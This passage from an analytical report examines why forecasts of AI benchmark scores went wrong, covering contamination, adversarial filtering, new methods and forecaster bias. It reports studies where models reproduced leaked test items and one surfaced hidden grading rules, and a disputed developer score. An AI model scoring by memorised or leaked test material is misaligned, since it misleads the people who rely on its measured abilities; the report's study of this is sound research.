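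Next, they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems that the model had answered correctly. The model did about as well on the new versions. A sample of 20 is too small to rule out that leaks inflated the score by a few points, but it's large enough to test whether leaks explain the entire error. If leaks did, around 15 of the 20 correct answers would have come from memory, and the model should have failed most of those once the numbers changed.

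The last check compared the model's solutions with the official ones. The model wrote 256 solutions to each test problem, and for 160 of the 5,000 problems at least one correct solution was nearly identical to the official text. Most of these solutions were short, so some of the similarity may be coincidence. Even if the model had memorized all 160 and could not have solved any otherwise, they would account for only 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy held up when the researchers discarded the solutions that most resembled the official ones. However, this check would not detect a model that had memorized a final answer and written its own working.

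Larger models memorize more, so the 540-billion-parameter version might have done worse on these checks. But it trained on much less of the mathematical data, 26 billion tokens against 109 billion for the smaller version. A leaked page would have appeared in its training data less than once on average, compared with between two and three times for the smaller version. A leak in the general text is also unlikely to have mattered much, because PaLM, the model Google turned into Minerva, had trained on the same text and scored only 8.8% on MATH.

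Lewkowycz and colleagues also gave Minerva Poland's national math exam, apparently the one held in May 2022, a few weeks before they published. The largest version scored 65%. The exam is easier than MATH, so the scores aren't comparable, but a model that had memorized three-quarters of its correct MATH answers would be unlikely to do so well on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study in which Srivastava and colleagues generated new versions of MATH problems with different numbers. The results suggested substantial contamination even in frontier models. Those models came after Minerva, when MATH had been public for longer, so the results are a reason to be suspicious of later MATH scores but are weak evidence about Minerva's 2022 score.

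### Larger effects in newer models

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found signs of larger inflation by testing models on the AIME from 2024 and 2025. To allow for differences in difficulty, the paper treated scores from the two years as equivalent if they put human contestants at the same percentile. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a harder and less famous contest whose problems are probably rarer in training data.

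The 40-point gap is larger than the error on MATH, so inflation on that scale is possible. But each AIME has only 30 problems, so for a model that solves 80% of them, the standard error of the difference between two years is about 10 points. All the models also took the same two tests, so if the 2024 problems happened to suit language models better than people, nearly every model would show a gap. Balunovic and colleagues also count tuning as a form of contamination, and their comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of leaked items.

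The researchers found similar versions of 8 of the 2025 contest's 30 problems online, though these were mostly easy ones that didn't affect the overall results. If the 2025 test is slightly contaminated too, the comparison understates the score inflation on the older one.

A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how much leaks can raise scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 10,000 clean examples plus six complete benchmarks, each included three times. Its average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%, a larger gain than training on every test item produced. A bigger model or more repetitions would probably have inflated the scores more.

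The most direct evidence of leaks comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which tested four open base models (models trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval, a coding test, including a spelling mistake in one of the HumanEval originals.

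The researchers then marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell by 16.6 points, from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This method probably overcorrects, because ERNIE could have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them. If ERNIE was really about as capable as the other models, the leaks added only 5 to 7 points, which was its original lead over them. The method can also miss leaks, since a model may know an answer without being able to recite the question.

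None of the four models reproduced a complete item from MATH-500. The search may have missed some, but this is some evidence that MATH isn't among the most contaminated benchmarks.

Models also show signs of contamination on programming tasks. The same researchers reran MaxxBench, which slightly alters 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers treat the drops as evidence of tuning, but leaks or harder tasks could also explain some of them.

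The researchers found better evidence of leaks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where hidden tests check a model's work. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, though the task never mentions them. During ordinary attempts, its output included hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Another language model counted these cases, so some may be mistakes.

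Leading American models have probably been trained on some test items as well. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess missing parts of test items, and their guesses were correct much more often on established benchmarks than on newly generated ones. The experiment doesn't show how many points this exposure added to their scores.

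The table compares the measured effects with the error on MATH.

| Measurement | Effect in points | Share of the 37.6-point error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K against new problems, worst models | about 8 | 21% |
| Deliberate training on six benchmarks | 10.8 | 29% |
| AIME 2024 against AIME 2025, many models | 10 to 20 | 27–53% |
| Altered coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.8 | 42% |
| Leaked items marked wrong, ERNIE | 16.6 | 44% |
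| AIME 2024 against AIME 2025, QwQ-Preview | about 40 | 106% |

The effects come from different tests and models, so they are only a rough guide to how much contamination could have raised scores on MATH. Except for QwQ-Preview's, none is much more than half the size of the forecast error. Subtracting 20 points from Minerva's score still leaves 30.3%, and the forecasters had thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

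Contamination is a more plausible explanation for smaller errors. Inflation of 10 to 16 points would account for at least half of the 20-point error on Cybench, and for most or all of the 12.6-point error on OSWorld, if forecasters hadn't expected any. Nobody seems to have measured inflation on either benchmark for the record-setting models. If leaks are becoming more common, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* argues, forecasters who rely on past trends will underestimate future scores even if real progress is steady.

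### Errors on new and private tests

If contamination were the main cause of the errors, forecasts should have been much more accurate for benchmarks whose problems the models couldn't have seen. The table groups the benchmarks by how easily their problems could have entered training data.

| Benchmark | Test items | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2022 | public | +37.6 |
| MMLU, 2022 | public | about +11 |
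| Cybench, 2025 | public | +20 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | public | +12.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | public | −7.1 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | private | +0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | regularly updated | at least +19 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro about as badly as on Cybench. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) keep adding problems from recent programming contests to LiveCodeBench Pro to make leaks less likely. When they published, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. New problems don't rule out contamination, because a developer can still train the next model on them before testing it.

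FrontierMath's problems are private, yet the forecast was clearly too low on those with sound answers. When the problems with faulty answers, a large share of the total, are included, the forecast was almost exact, which seems to fit the contamination explanation better. Scores on the private Tier 4 problems have since risen far above what Manifold's traders expected for 2026. Balunovic and colleagues point out that privacy is imperfect, because the creators of private benchmarks may give some organizations access to them.

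The International Mathematical Olympiad uses new problems every year, so models can't have memorized the answers. Tournament participants had given AI a very low chance of winning gold by 2025, but systems that their developers hadn't released won gold that year. Among the publicly available models that Balunovic and colleagues tested on the same problems, GPT-5 did best, with 16 of 42 points, 3 short of a bronze. A forecaster considering only public models would have been right to expect no gold, so the error depended on what the laboratories could do with their unreleased systems.

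Scores can also rise very quickly on new problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, compares two years of the USA Mathematical Olympiad, in which contestants write full proofs. The best model available before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on it. On the 2026 contest, GPT-5.4 scored 95% after human graders had reviewed the marks. GPT-5.5 scored 98%, but OpenAI released it after the contest, so its training data might have included the problems. Each contest has only six problems, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. Still, the rise from the 2025 score to GPT-5.4's is about 5.9 units of log-odds, more than twice the gain on MATH that surprised forecasters in 2022.

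The contamination explanation fits SWE-bench Verified worst. OpenAI's audit found that models from three companies had memorized some of its published fixes, which is better evidence of leaks than exists for any other benchmark in the table. Contamination should have pushed the score above the forecast, but the score was 7.1 points below it. Respondents may have overestimated how much contamination would inflate the score, or how capable the models would be.

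The comparison is limited because the tests differ in subject and difficulty as well as in how easily their items could leak. A better study would have the same people forecast scores on an old test and a new one of equal difficulty. If contamination explains the errors, they should be larger on the old test. Annual contests such as the AIME would suit this well, but nobody seems to have tried it.

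## Whether adversarial test design explains the errors

Benchmark designers often make a test hard by aiming it at the weaknesses of current models. The first scores are then very low, and a forecaster who takes them as a measure of what models can do may predict too little progress. Researchers call such tests adversarial, but the word covers three different designs:

- With altered inputs, an attacker changes each test item to fool the model that is taking the test. In the attacked version of CIFAR-10, the attacker changes the pixels of photographs.
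- With adversarial filtering, designers try out candidate questions on existing models and keep the ones that the models answer wrongly. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, is one example. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is another.
- With tasks that are easy for people, designers look for problems that ordinary people can solve and models can't. The best-known examples are the ARC-AGI puzzles.

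These designs should affect forecasts differently. Attackers design new attacks for each new model. Filtered questions, however, stay the same after release, and a new model may not share the weaknesses of the older models used to filter them.

### How filtering lowers a score

Suppose a model solves half of a large pool of questions with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1, so its average score is 40%. The designers give it each question once and keep only those it gets wrong. That leaves 30% of the easier half and 90% of the harder half, so easier questions make up a quarter of the new test.

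The model's recorded score on the kept questions is 0%, because the designers removed every question it answered correctly. If it takes the same test again, it should score 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 25%, without having improved, because some of its original failures were bad luck. A forecaster who starts from 0% will therefore predict too low a score, even if nobody releases a better model.

More generally, if p is the chance of solving a question and μ is its average over all the questions, the expected score on the second try is

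$$\mu-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{1-\mu}.$$

In the example, μ is 0.4 and the variance of p is 0.09, so the score falls by 15 points. Filtering makes a test harder only to the extent that some questions are harder than others. If the model had a 40% chance on every question, the variance would be zero and the model would score 40% again.

Designers can filter more strictly by requiring several failures. The table continues the example, treating the attempts as independent.

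| Failures required | Questions kept | Score on the next try |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 25% |
| 2 | 45% | 16% |
| 6 | 27% | 10% |

Now suppose another company's model also averages 40%, but its successes are unrelated to the first model's. On the questions that the first model failed once, the second model will score 40% and the first will score 25%. When the second company publishes its result, the record will rise by 15 points although neither model is better than the other. Real models share many weaknesses, so the gap should usually be smaller.

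Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If 40 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong official answers, models will be marked wrong on nearly all of them. If the models solve 80% of the other 960 and the designers keep only the questions the models fail, the test will have 192 sound questions and about 40 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 4% to about 17%. This lowers the highest score a model can realistically reach, so filtering can make later forecasts too high as well as early ones too low.

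### The penalty for the model that did the filtering

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the penalty on four language tests with 18 models. Its filter uses one model to turn each question into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, removes the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats until few such questions remain.

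The researchers filtered each test with each of 18 models, then ran all the models on every version. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would get about a third right. Almost every model ranked several places lower on a test filtered with that same model, and none ranked higher.

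The same thing seems to happen when people write questions to fool a particular model. In ANLI, a similar test, people wrote the second and third rounds to fool a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored near chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. This result is tentative because Phang and colleagues had only two targeted models to examine.

They also found that stronger filtering models left more questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of those questions may be hard or ambiguous rather than mislabeled, but the pattern is consistent with faulty answer keys.

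These experiments are good evidence that the penalty exists. They are weaker evidence of its size today, because the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and didn't include large text generators such as GPT-3. HellaSwag dates from the same period. Its designers had already made one filtered test, SWAG, and used better models to filter the replacement. Nobody seems to have published scored forecasts for HellaSwag, so Humanity's Last Exam is the more useful case.

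### How the organisers filtered Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from nearly 1,000 experts. A program screened each proposed question by putting it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Questions without images also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

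About 13,000 questions passed the screening, out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the writers improve them, and the organisers chose the 2,500 that make up the public test. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

According to the University of Sydney (2026), the screening is why first scores were so far below those on other popular tests, where chatbots scored above 90%. That is probably part of the reason, but the experts were also trying to write extremely hard questions, with prizes of up to $5,000 for the best. The two effects are difficult to separate without scores on the rejected questions.

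The table shows the launch scores on the questions without images, which all eight models could take.

| Model | Helped filter the questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% |

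These scores come from new attempts, so they already include gains on questions that models first missed through bad luck. Phan and colleagues attribute the filtering models' scores above zero mainly to randomness in the models' answers. They chose not to remove the questions that models got right the second time, and they warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. A forecaster who started from o1's published score had an error about 8 points smaller than one who started from zero.

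The table gives little clear evidence that filtering lowered the scores of the models used for it. Grok 2 was not used for filtering but scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were. DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1 is small enough to be chance. The strongest possible sign of an effect is the gap between o1 and o3-mini, which is largest in mathematics, where o1 scored 7.4% and o3-mini 18.6%. In the humanities, o1 scored higher. This could mean that o3-mini was better at mathematics, or that filtering had removed the mathematics questions o1 could answer.

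### Forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam

If low launch scores misled forecasters, their predictions for the end of 2025 should have been too low. The organisers, Phan and colleagues, expected a fast rise. They called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by then, but gave no probability. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, omits that sentence. The highest score it reports is 25.3%, for GPT-5.

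Crowd forecasts were similar. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened in March and covered the full test, including the questions with images. When 14 people had answered, their median was 64.6%, with the middle half of the combined forecast between 50.6% and 75.1%. With 24 people, Metaculus showed 55.4%. By October, 54 people had answered and the median was 51.9%, with the middle half between 40.1% and 62.5%.

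In May, traders on Manifold's *Humanity's Last Exam score in 2025* expected a score of 53.8% and put the chance of a score above 50% at 55%. By December, they had lowered that chance to 11%.

The record at the end of 2025 was probably about 38%. Good Judgment Open's public forecasting question *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) lists 38.3%, by Gemini 3 Pro, as the highest score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard on 2 February 2026. The record five weeks earlier can't have been higher unless somebody corrected a score in between. Good Judgment Open doesn't state whether the model had tools such as web search.

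If we take 38.3% as the result, the October median was 13.6 points too high, and the result was just below the crowd's interquartile range. In log-odds, the error (result minus forecast) was −0.55, the same as for SWE-bench Verified. The earliest median, 64.6%, was 26.3 points too high.

Metaculus and Manifold may have used a different score to settle their questions. Manifold's rules allow credible sources other than the official leaderboard, so a developer's own result, perhaps achieved with tools, could have counted. But the October forecast would have been too low only if that result was above 51.9%, and Manifold's traders thought even a score of 50% was unlikely in December.

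Flawed answers don't explain the error either. Expert reviewers disagreed with an estimated 15.4% of the public answers, after the question writers had a chance to reply. Even if models got all of those questions wrong, they could still score up to about 85%, well above the forecasts.

So forecasters were too optimistic about a test whose design should have made them too pessimistic. Their forecast of 52% was almost four times the best launch score, so they clearly hadn't just extended the launch scores. They may have known that scores on filtered tests tend to rise quickly and allowed too much for this, or they may have overestimated the models. The organisers' figure of 50% may also have influenced them.

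If filtering had pushed the launch scores far below the models' real ability, scores should have risen unusually fast in the first year. The rise from launch to 38.3% was 2.0 units of log-odds measured from o1's score on the full test, or 1.4 measured from o3-mini's. Scores on OSWorld rose 2.1 units in 2025, and those on Cybench rose 1.7 to 2.1, depending on the starting record, although neither test consists of questions that models had already failed. The comparison shows no sign of a large effect from filtering, but it can't rule out a small one because the tests cover very different subjects.

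Scores then rose quickly in early 2026. The record scores Wu and colleagues collected in April were 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Models without tools therefore passed 50% at most about four months after the date Phan and colleagues had suggested.

The forecast on Good Judgment Open for December 2026 may turn out too low. Soon after the question opened in February, the forecast gave a 34% chance of a score between 50% and 55%, 45% for 55% to 65%, and 21% for 65% to 75%. A day earlier, it had given all seven possible answers the same chance, which suggests that only one or a few people had made a forecast. If the dashboard's testers get results like those from April, the 50% to 55% range is already ruled out.

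### ARC-AGI and tasks that people find easy

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by the AI researcher François Chollet, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the later versions. It wants them to show the gap between "what's easy for humans and hard for AI", according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

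The foundation also tested its puzzles on people. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle within two attempts, although the average person scored 60%. Wrong official answers are therefore less likely to cap scores at a low level than on Humanity's Last Exam, because a puzzle with a wrong answer would probably have failed this check.

One scored forecast for the original version was much too slow. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) had a median date of 8 July 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced o3. The error is in the direction one would expect from adversarial design, but only four people had made forecasts.

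Forecasts for the 2025 ARC Prize contest, which used ARC-AGI-2, were better. In July 2025, 124 people on Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) gave a median of 24% for the top score on the contest's public leaderboard at the end of August. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) asked for the winner's final score. Its 17 forecasters put a 54% chance on 20% to 30%, which was the correct range, 15% on lower scores and 32% on higher ones. (The published figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

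This was easier than predicting a record a year ahead, because forecasters could watch the leaderboard until the question closed in early November. The result covers only systems entered in the contest. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. An accurate forecast of the contest result could therefore have been more than 50 points too low for the best AI systems.

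For those systems, the launch scores were a very poor guide. In the spring of 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, and versions with more computing time failed to respond on most puzzles. The rise from 3.0% to 84.6% is 5.2 units of log-odds, about twice the 2022 gain on MATH. Nobody seems to have published a scored forecast of the overall ARC-AGI-2 record, so it's unclear whether forecasters underestimated it.

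ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. The leading models scored below 1% when it launched in March 2026.

The harness, the software that connects a model to the test, may account for some of the low scores at launch. A trader on Manifold pointed to a report that Opus 4.6 had reached about 80% on the public environments with a fairly simple harness. Nobody had verified that result, and the official scores come from different environments, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Anyone forecasting ARC-AGI-3 scores had to predict both how good the models would be and which harness would count. There seems to be no scored forecast for this version either.

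Scores on ARC-AGI-2 may have risen fast partly because its designers built the tasks around a weakness that models shared at the time, so a method that fixed it would help with most of the tasks at once. By contrast, Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and learning more chemistry does little to help a model answer questions about Biblical Hebrew.

### Attacked photographs

On CIFAR-10 under attack, forecasters in the Hypermind contest expected somewhat too much progress.

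In an adversarial test, the attacker uses the model under test to work out which small changes to the pixels will fool it, so a new model has to resist more than the attacks that fooled earlier ones. Its score can even fall after publication if somebody finds a better attack. These are good reasons to expect slower progress than on a fixed set of questions, but a single modest forecast error is too little evidence to conclude that the test design caused it. Researchers may just have put less effort into this problem than forecasters assumed.

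### The direction of the errors

The table lists the adversarial tests for which the forecast can be usefully compared with the result. The crowd's median for the ARC Prize, near 26%, is based on the assumption that its probability was spread evenly within each range.

| Test | Design | Forecasters | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack, 2022 | altered inputs | Hypermind | forecast somewhat too high |
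| Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 | filtered questions | 54 | forecast about 14 points too high |
| Original ARC, date of 85% | easy for people | 4 | forecast about 18 months too late |
| ARC Prize 2025, winner's score | easy for people | 17 | between 6 points too high and 4 too low |

The forecasts didn't consistently err in one direction. Only the original ARC forecast clearly underestimated progress, and it had the fewest forecasters. Filtering could still have misled people who looked only at the launch scores, but the crowds on Metaculus and Manifold expected a rapid rise on Humanity's Last Exam, and scores rose more slowly than they predicted.

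Adversarial filtering also can't explain the largest early error, which was on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't select problems that models had failed, so the low starting score reflected how bad the models of 2021 were at competition mathematics.

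## Forecasters' mistakes and the rules that settle a forecast

Explanations based on saturation, contamination and adversarial design all attribute the errors to the benchmark. None of them accounts for the 37.6-point error on MATH, so this section looks at what forecasters failed to consider and which scores counted under the rules.

### Methods that forecasters didn't foresee

Google built Minerva by training PaLM, its general language model, on mathematical text. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested both on MATH, so their results show where the gain came from.

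| System | MATH score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Published record before Minerva | 6.9% | |
| PaLM | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| Minerva, one solution per problem | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| Minerva, majority vote of 64 solutions | 50.3% | 0.69 |

Mathematical training data made the biggest difference. The researchers collected 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific papers, and kept the formulas intact when processing the pages. They also put four solved problems in the prompt, which led the model to write out its reasoning step by step. These scores don't isolate how much that reasoning added.

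Majority voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while right answers agree. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 35% of the time and gives no particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time. A single attempt will probably fail, but in 64 attempts the right answer should appear about 22 times and the most common wrong answer about 6 times, so the vote will almost always be correct. If the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting lowers its score.

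Lewkowycz and colleagues cite papers from 2022 for step-by-step prompting and majority voting. Forecasters couldn't have read these papers before Hypermind stopped taking entries in September 2021.

By mid-2022, other models could also score higher than published results showed. In the same tests, OpenAI's davinci-002, which was already publicly available, scored 19.1%. Even without Minerva, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too low if anyone had tested davinci-002 this way and published the result.

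The next big change in method came in late 2024 with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Developers train these models to work at length on a single attempt, whereas majority voting uses extra computing time on many separate attempts. The record on FrontierMath rose from 2% to about 25% within roughly a month of the benchmark's release. Binksmith and colleagues report that o1 scored 23% and o3 58% on OpenAI's own set of professional hacking problems. In its annual impact report, Epoch AI (2026) credits reasoning models with helping to speed up progress on leading benchmarks.

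If unforeseen methods explain the errors, forecasts should be much too low just before a new method arrives and fairly accurate otherwise. That fits the record quite well. Forecasters guessed far too low before Minerva and o3, and most were close on MATH in the year after Minerva. The weakness of this explanation is that somebody can nearly always point to a new method after a jump in scores. Forecasters also didn't need to guess what the method would be, only to allow enough for the chance of one.

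### A good forecast for partly the wrong reasons

Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023 is unusual because he published his reasoning as well as his numbers. He listed the ways MATH scores might improve and guessed how many points each could add. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in*, he estimated how much each had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Guess in July 2022 | Estimate in 2023 |
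|---|---|---|
| A better method than majority voting | 8 points, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical training data | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not considered | 2 |

The estimates add up to 18 points, about one less than the actual gain. His median forecast was only 3.4 points too high, but he had expected about 13 points from the first two sources, and they contributed −1. The two sources he had doubted would happen contributed 9 points.

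The new record came from a version of GPT-4 with less mathematical training than Minerva. Steinhardt hadn't considered that a model could set a record while being worse than the previous record holder in one respect. He had also expected better reasoning to come from better prompts. Instead, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 write solutions to MATH's training problems, kept those with the right final answer, and trained the model on them. They did this only to make the format of its solutions consistent, but Steinhardt thinks it also raised accuracy, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%.

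His estimates for 2023 are also partly guesswork, since OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training data. Even so, the table is a good reason not to infer too much from one accurate median, because the same understanding of the field would have produced a much worse forecast if the errors in the separate guesses hadn't cancelled. His reasoning about MMLU was more accurate. He correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements to language models.

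### Anchoring and ignored trends

Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has just seen, such as the current record. If forecasters anchor on the record, they will expect only part of the gain that occurs. Hypermind's forecasters expected 13% of the actual gain on MATH for June 2022 and about 39% of the actual gain on MMLU. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecasts implied 57% of the actual gain on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld, 98% on FrontierMath and, measured from the best single-attempt score, 138% on SWE-bench Verified.

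Anchoring could therefore have played a large part in 2021, but it can't be a general explanation for the 2025 forecasts. Even the 2021 figures are weak evidence of anchoring, because any reason for expecting slow progress would produce the same figures. A better test would be to show different people different starting scores. AI Digest did something close to this when it updated the scores on its survey page partway through, but it made the update because of o3, so nobody can separate the effect of the new scores from that of the news about o3.

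People who write forecasting questions can anchor too. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* offered five answer ranges. Four together covered scores from 2% to 30%, and the last covered everything from 30% to 100%. Traders eventually put 89% on the last range, which was correct, but the odds no longer showed whether they expected a score of 35% or 95%. Manifold sent them to a duplicate question with "more appropriate buckets".

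Some forecasters ignore past trends, as several respondents apparently did on Cybench. Respondents' explanations for their RE-Bench forecasts suggest that using trends helps. According to Epoch AI, people who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely more on earlier rates of improvement, and the actual result was 1.13. Those who forecast below 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called the forecast a naive guess. Those who forecast above 1.2 tended to argue that developers would optimise for such tasks. But few respondents explained their forecasts, and those who extrapolated got different answers depending on which past scores they used.

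The record score on MATH was 6.9% when the benchmark came out in March 2021 and still 6.9% that August, so ignoring an upward trend can't explain the forecasting error for 2022.

### Whether respondents overreacted to o3

After OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks respondents overreacted slightly to the news. They may instead have judged the pace of progress well but started from too high a score.

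OpenAI claimed just over 25% for o3 in December 2024. The survey page gave 24%, which Binksmith and colleagues describe as their best guess after allowing for the cost of running the model. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025. The model scored only about 10%. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) suggests that OpenAI may have used a different version of the model or a different test setup. OpenAI's chief research officer had said the higher score came from "aggressive" use of computing time during the test.

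Respondents who saw a starting score of 24% and predicted about 51% expected a gain of 1.19 units of log-odds. The table applies the same gain to each starting score.

| Score for o3 | Source | Forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | AI Digest's estimate | 51% |
| 18.7% | Epoch AI's highest result | 43% |
| about 10% | Epoch AI's first test | 27% |

The result was 40.7%. If respondents had started from Epoch AI's best score for o3 and expected the same pace, their forecast would have been almost right, so most of their apparent overreaction may have come from a bad starting score. They couldn't have corrected that score, because the survey closed three months before Epoch AI tested the model.

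OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and commissioned 300 problems that form its core, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI concedes there that it hadn't been clear enough about the relationship. Binksmith and colleagues note that OpenAI has the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50. The difference between the scores doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers, but a developer's access to them is a good reason to settle a question with an independent test, as the survey did.

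### Intervals that are too narrow

The clearest evidence of overconfidence comes from questions that haven't resolved yet. Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the intervals for this question could be right, whatever the outcome. If half of a group answers "60% to 80%" and the other half "85% to 95%", no result can fall inside both ranges, so at least half must be wrong. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all his questions. Calibrated forecasters could disagree this much on one question, but not on all of them.

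AI Digest's respondents did much better on the five benchmark questions, where about 81% of their 80% intervals contained the result. But they forecast only a year ahead, and giving intervals was optional. Carlini asked everyone for intervals, and his questions ranged from laundry robots to company valuations.

Narrow intervals don't explain why a median forecast is wrong. On MATH, a wider interval would have made the result look less extraordinary, but the median would still have been 37.6 points too low.

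### A record is the best of many attempts

The state-of-the-art (SOTA) score is the highest anyone has reported, so it depends on how many systems people test as well as on how good the systems are. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) points out that this score tends to overestimate the best true performance, because luck affects every score and the highest one is likely to have benefited from it. If 100 teams guessed at random on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, each would expect to get 50% but the best team would probably score around 62%.

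For systems of equal ability whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n scores is

$$\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} n\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz .$$

The table assumes a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Number of systems | Expected record, compared with the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1.1 points |
| 10 | +3.1 points |
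| 100 | +5.0 points |
| 1,000 | +6.5 points |

A forecaster who predicts a typical leading system's score when the question is about the best of ten will be about 3 points too low. The effect is strongest on a new benchmark. Going from 2 systems to 100 raises the expected record by about 4 points even if AI does not improve, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.5. On an established benchmark, past records already include most of this effect, so extrapolating from them partly corrects for it.

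This can explain an error of a few points but not one of 20 or more, unless scores vary much more than the table assumes. Scores vary more on small tests, such as the 15 hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro. Real systems also differ in ability, which widens the gap between the best and the average, but that part of the gap isn't due to luck.

A single system's score can also be the best of many attempts. The RE-Bench record at the end of 2024 came from taking the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each task. This procedure raises human scores too. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, while the best of eight such attempts scored 1.27. Forecasters therefore had to predict how many attempts developers would run as well as how good the models would be.

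### Deadlines, excluded methods and code

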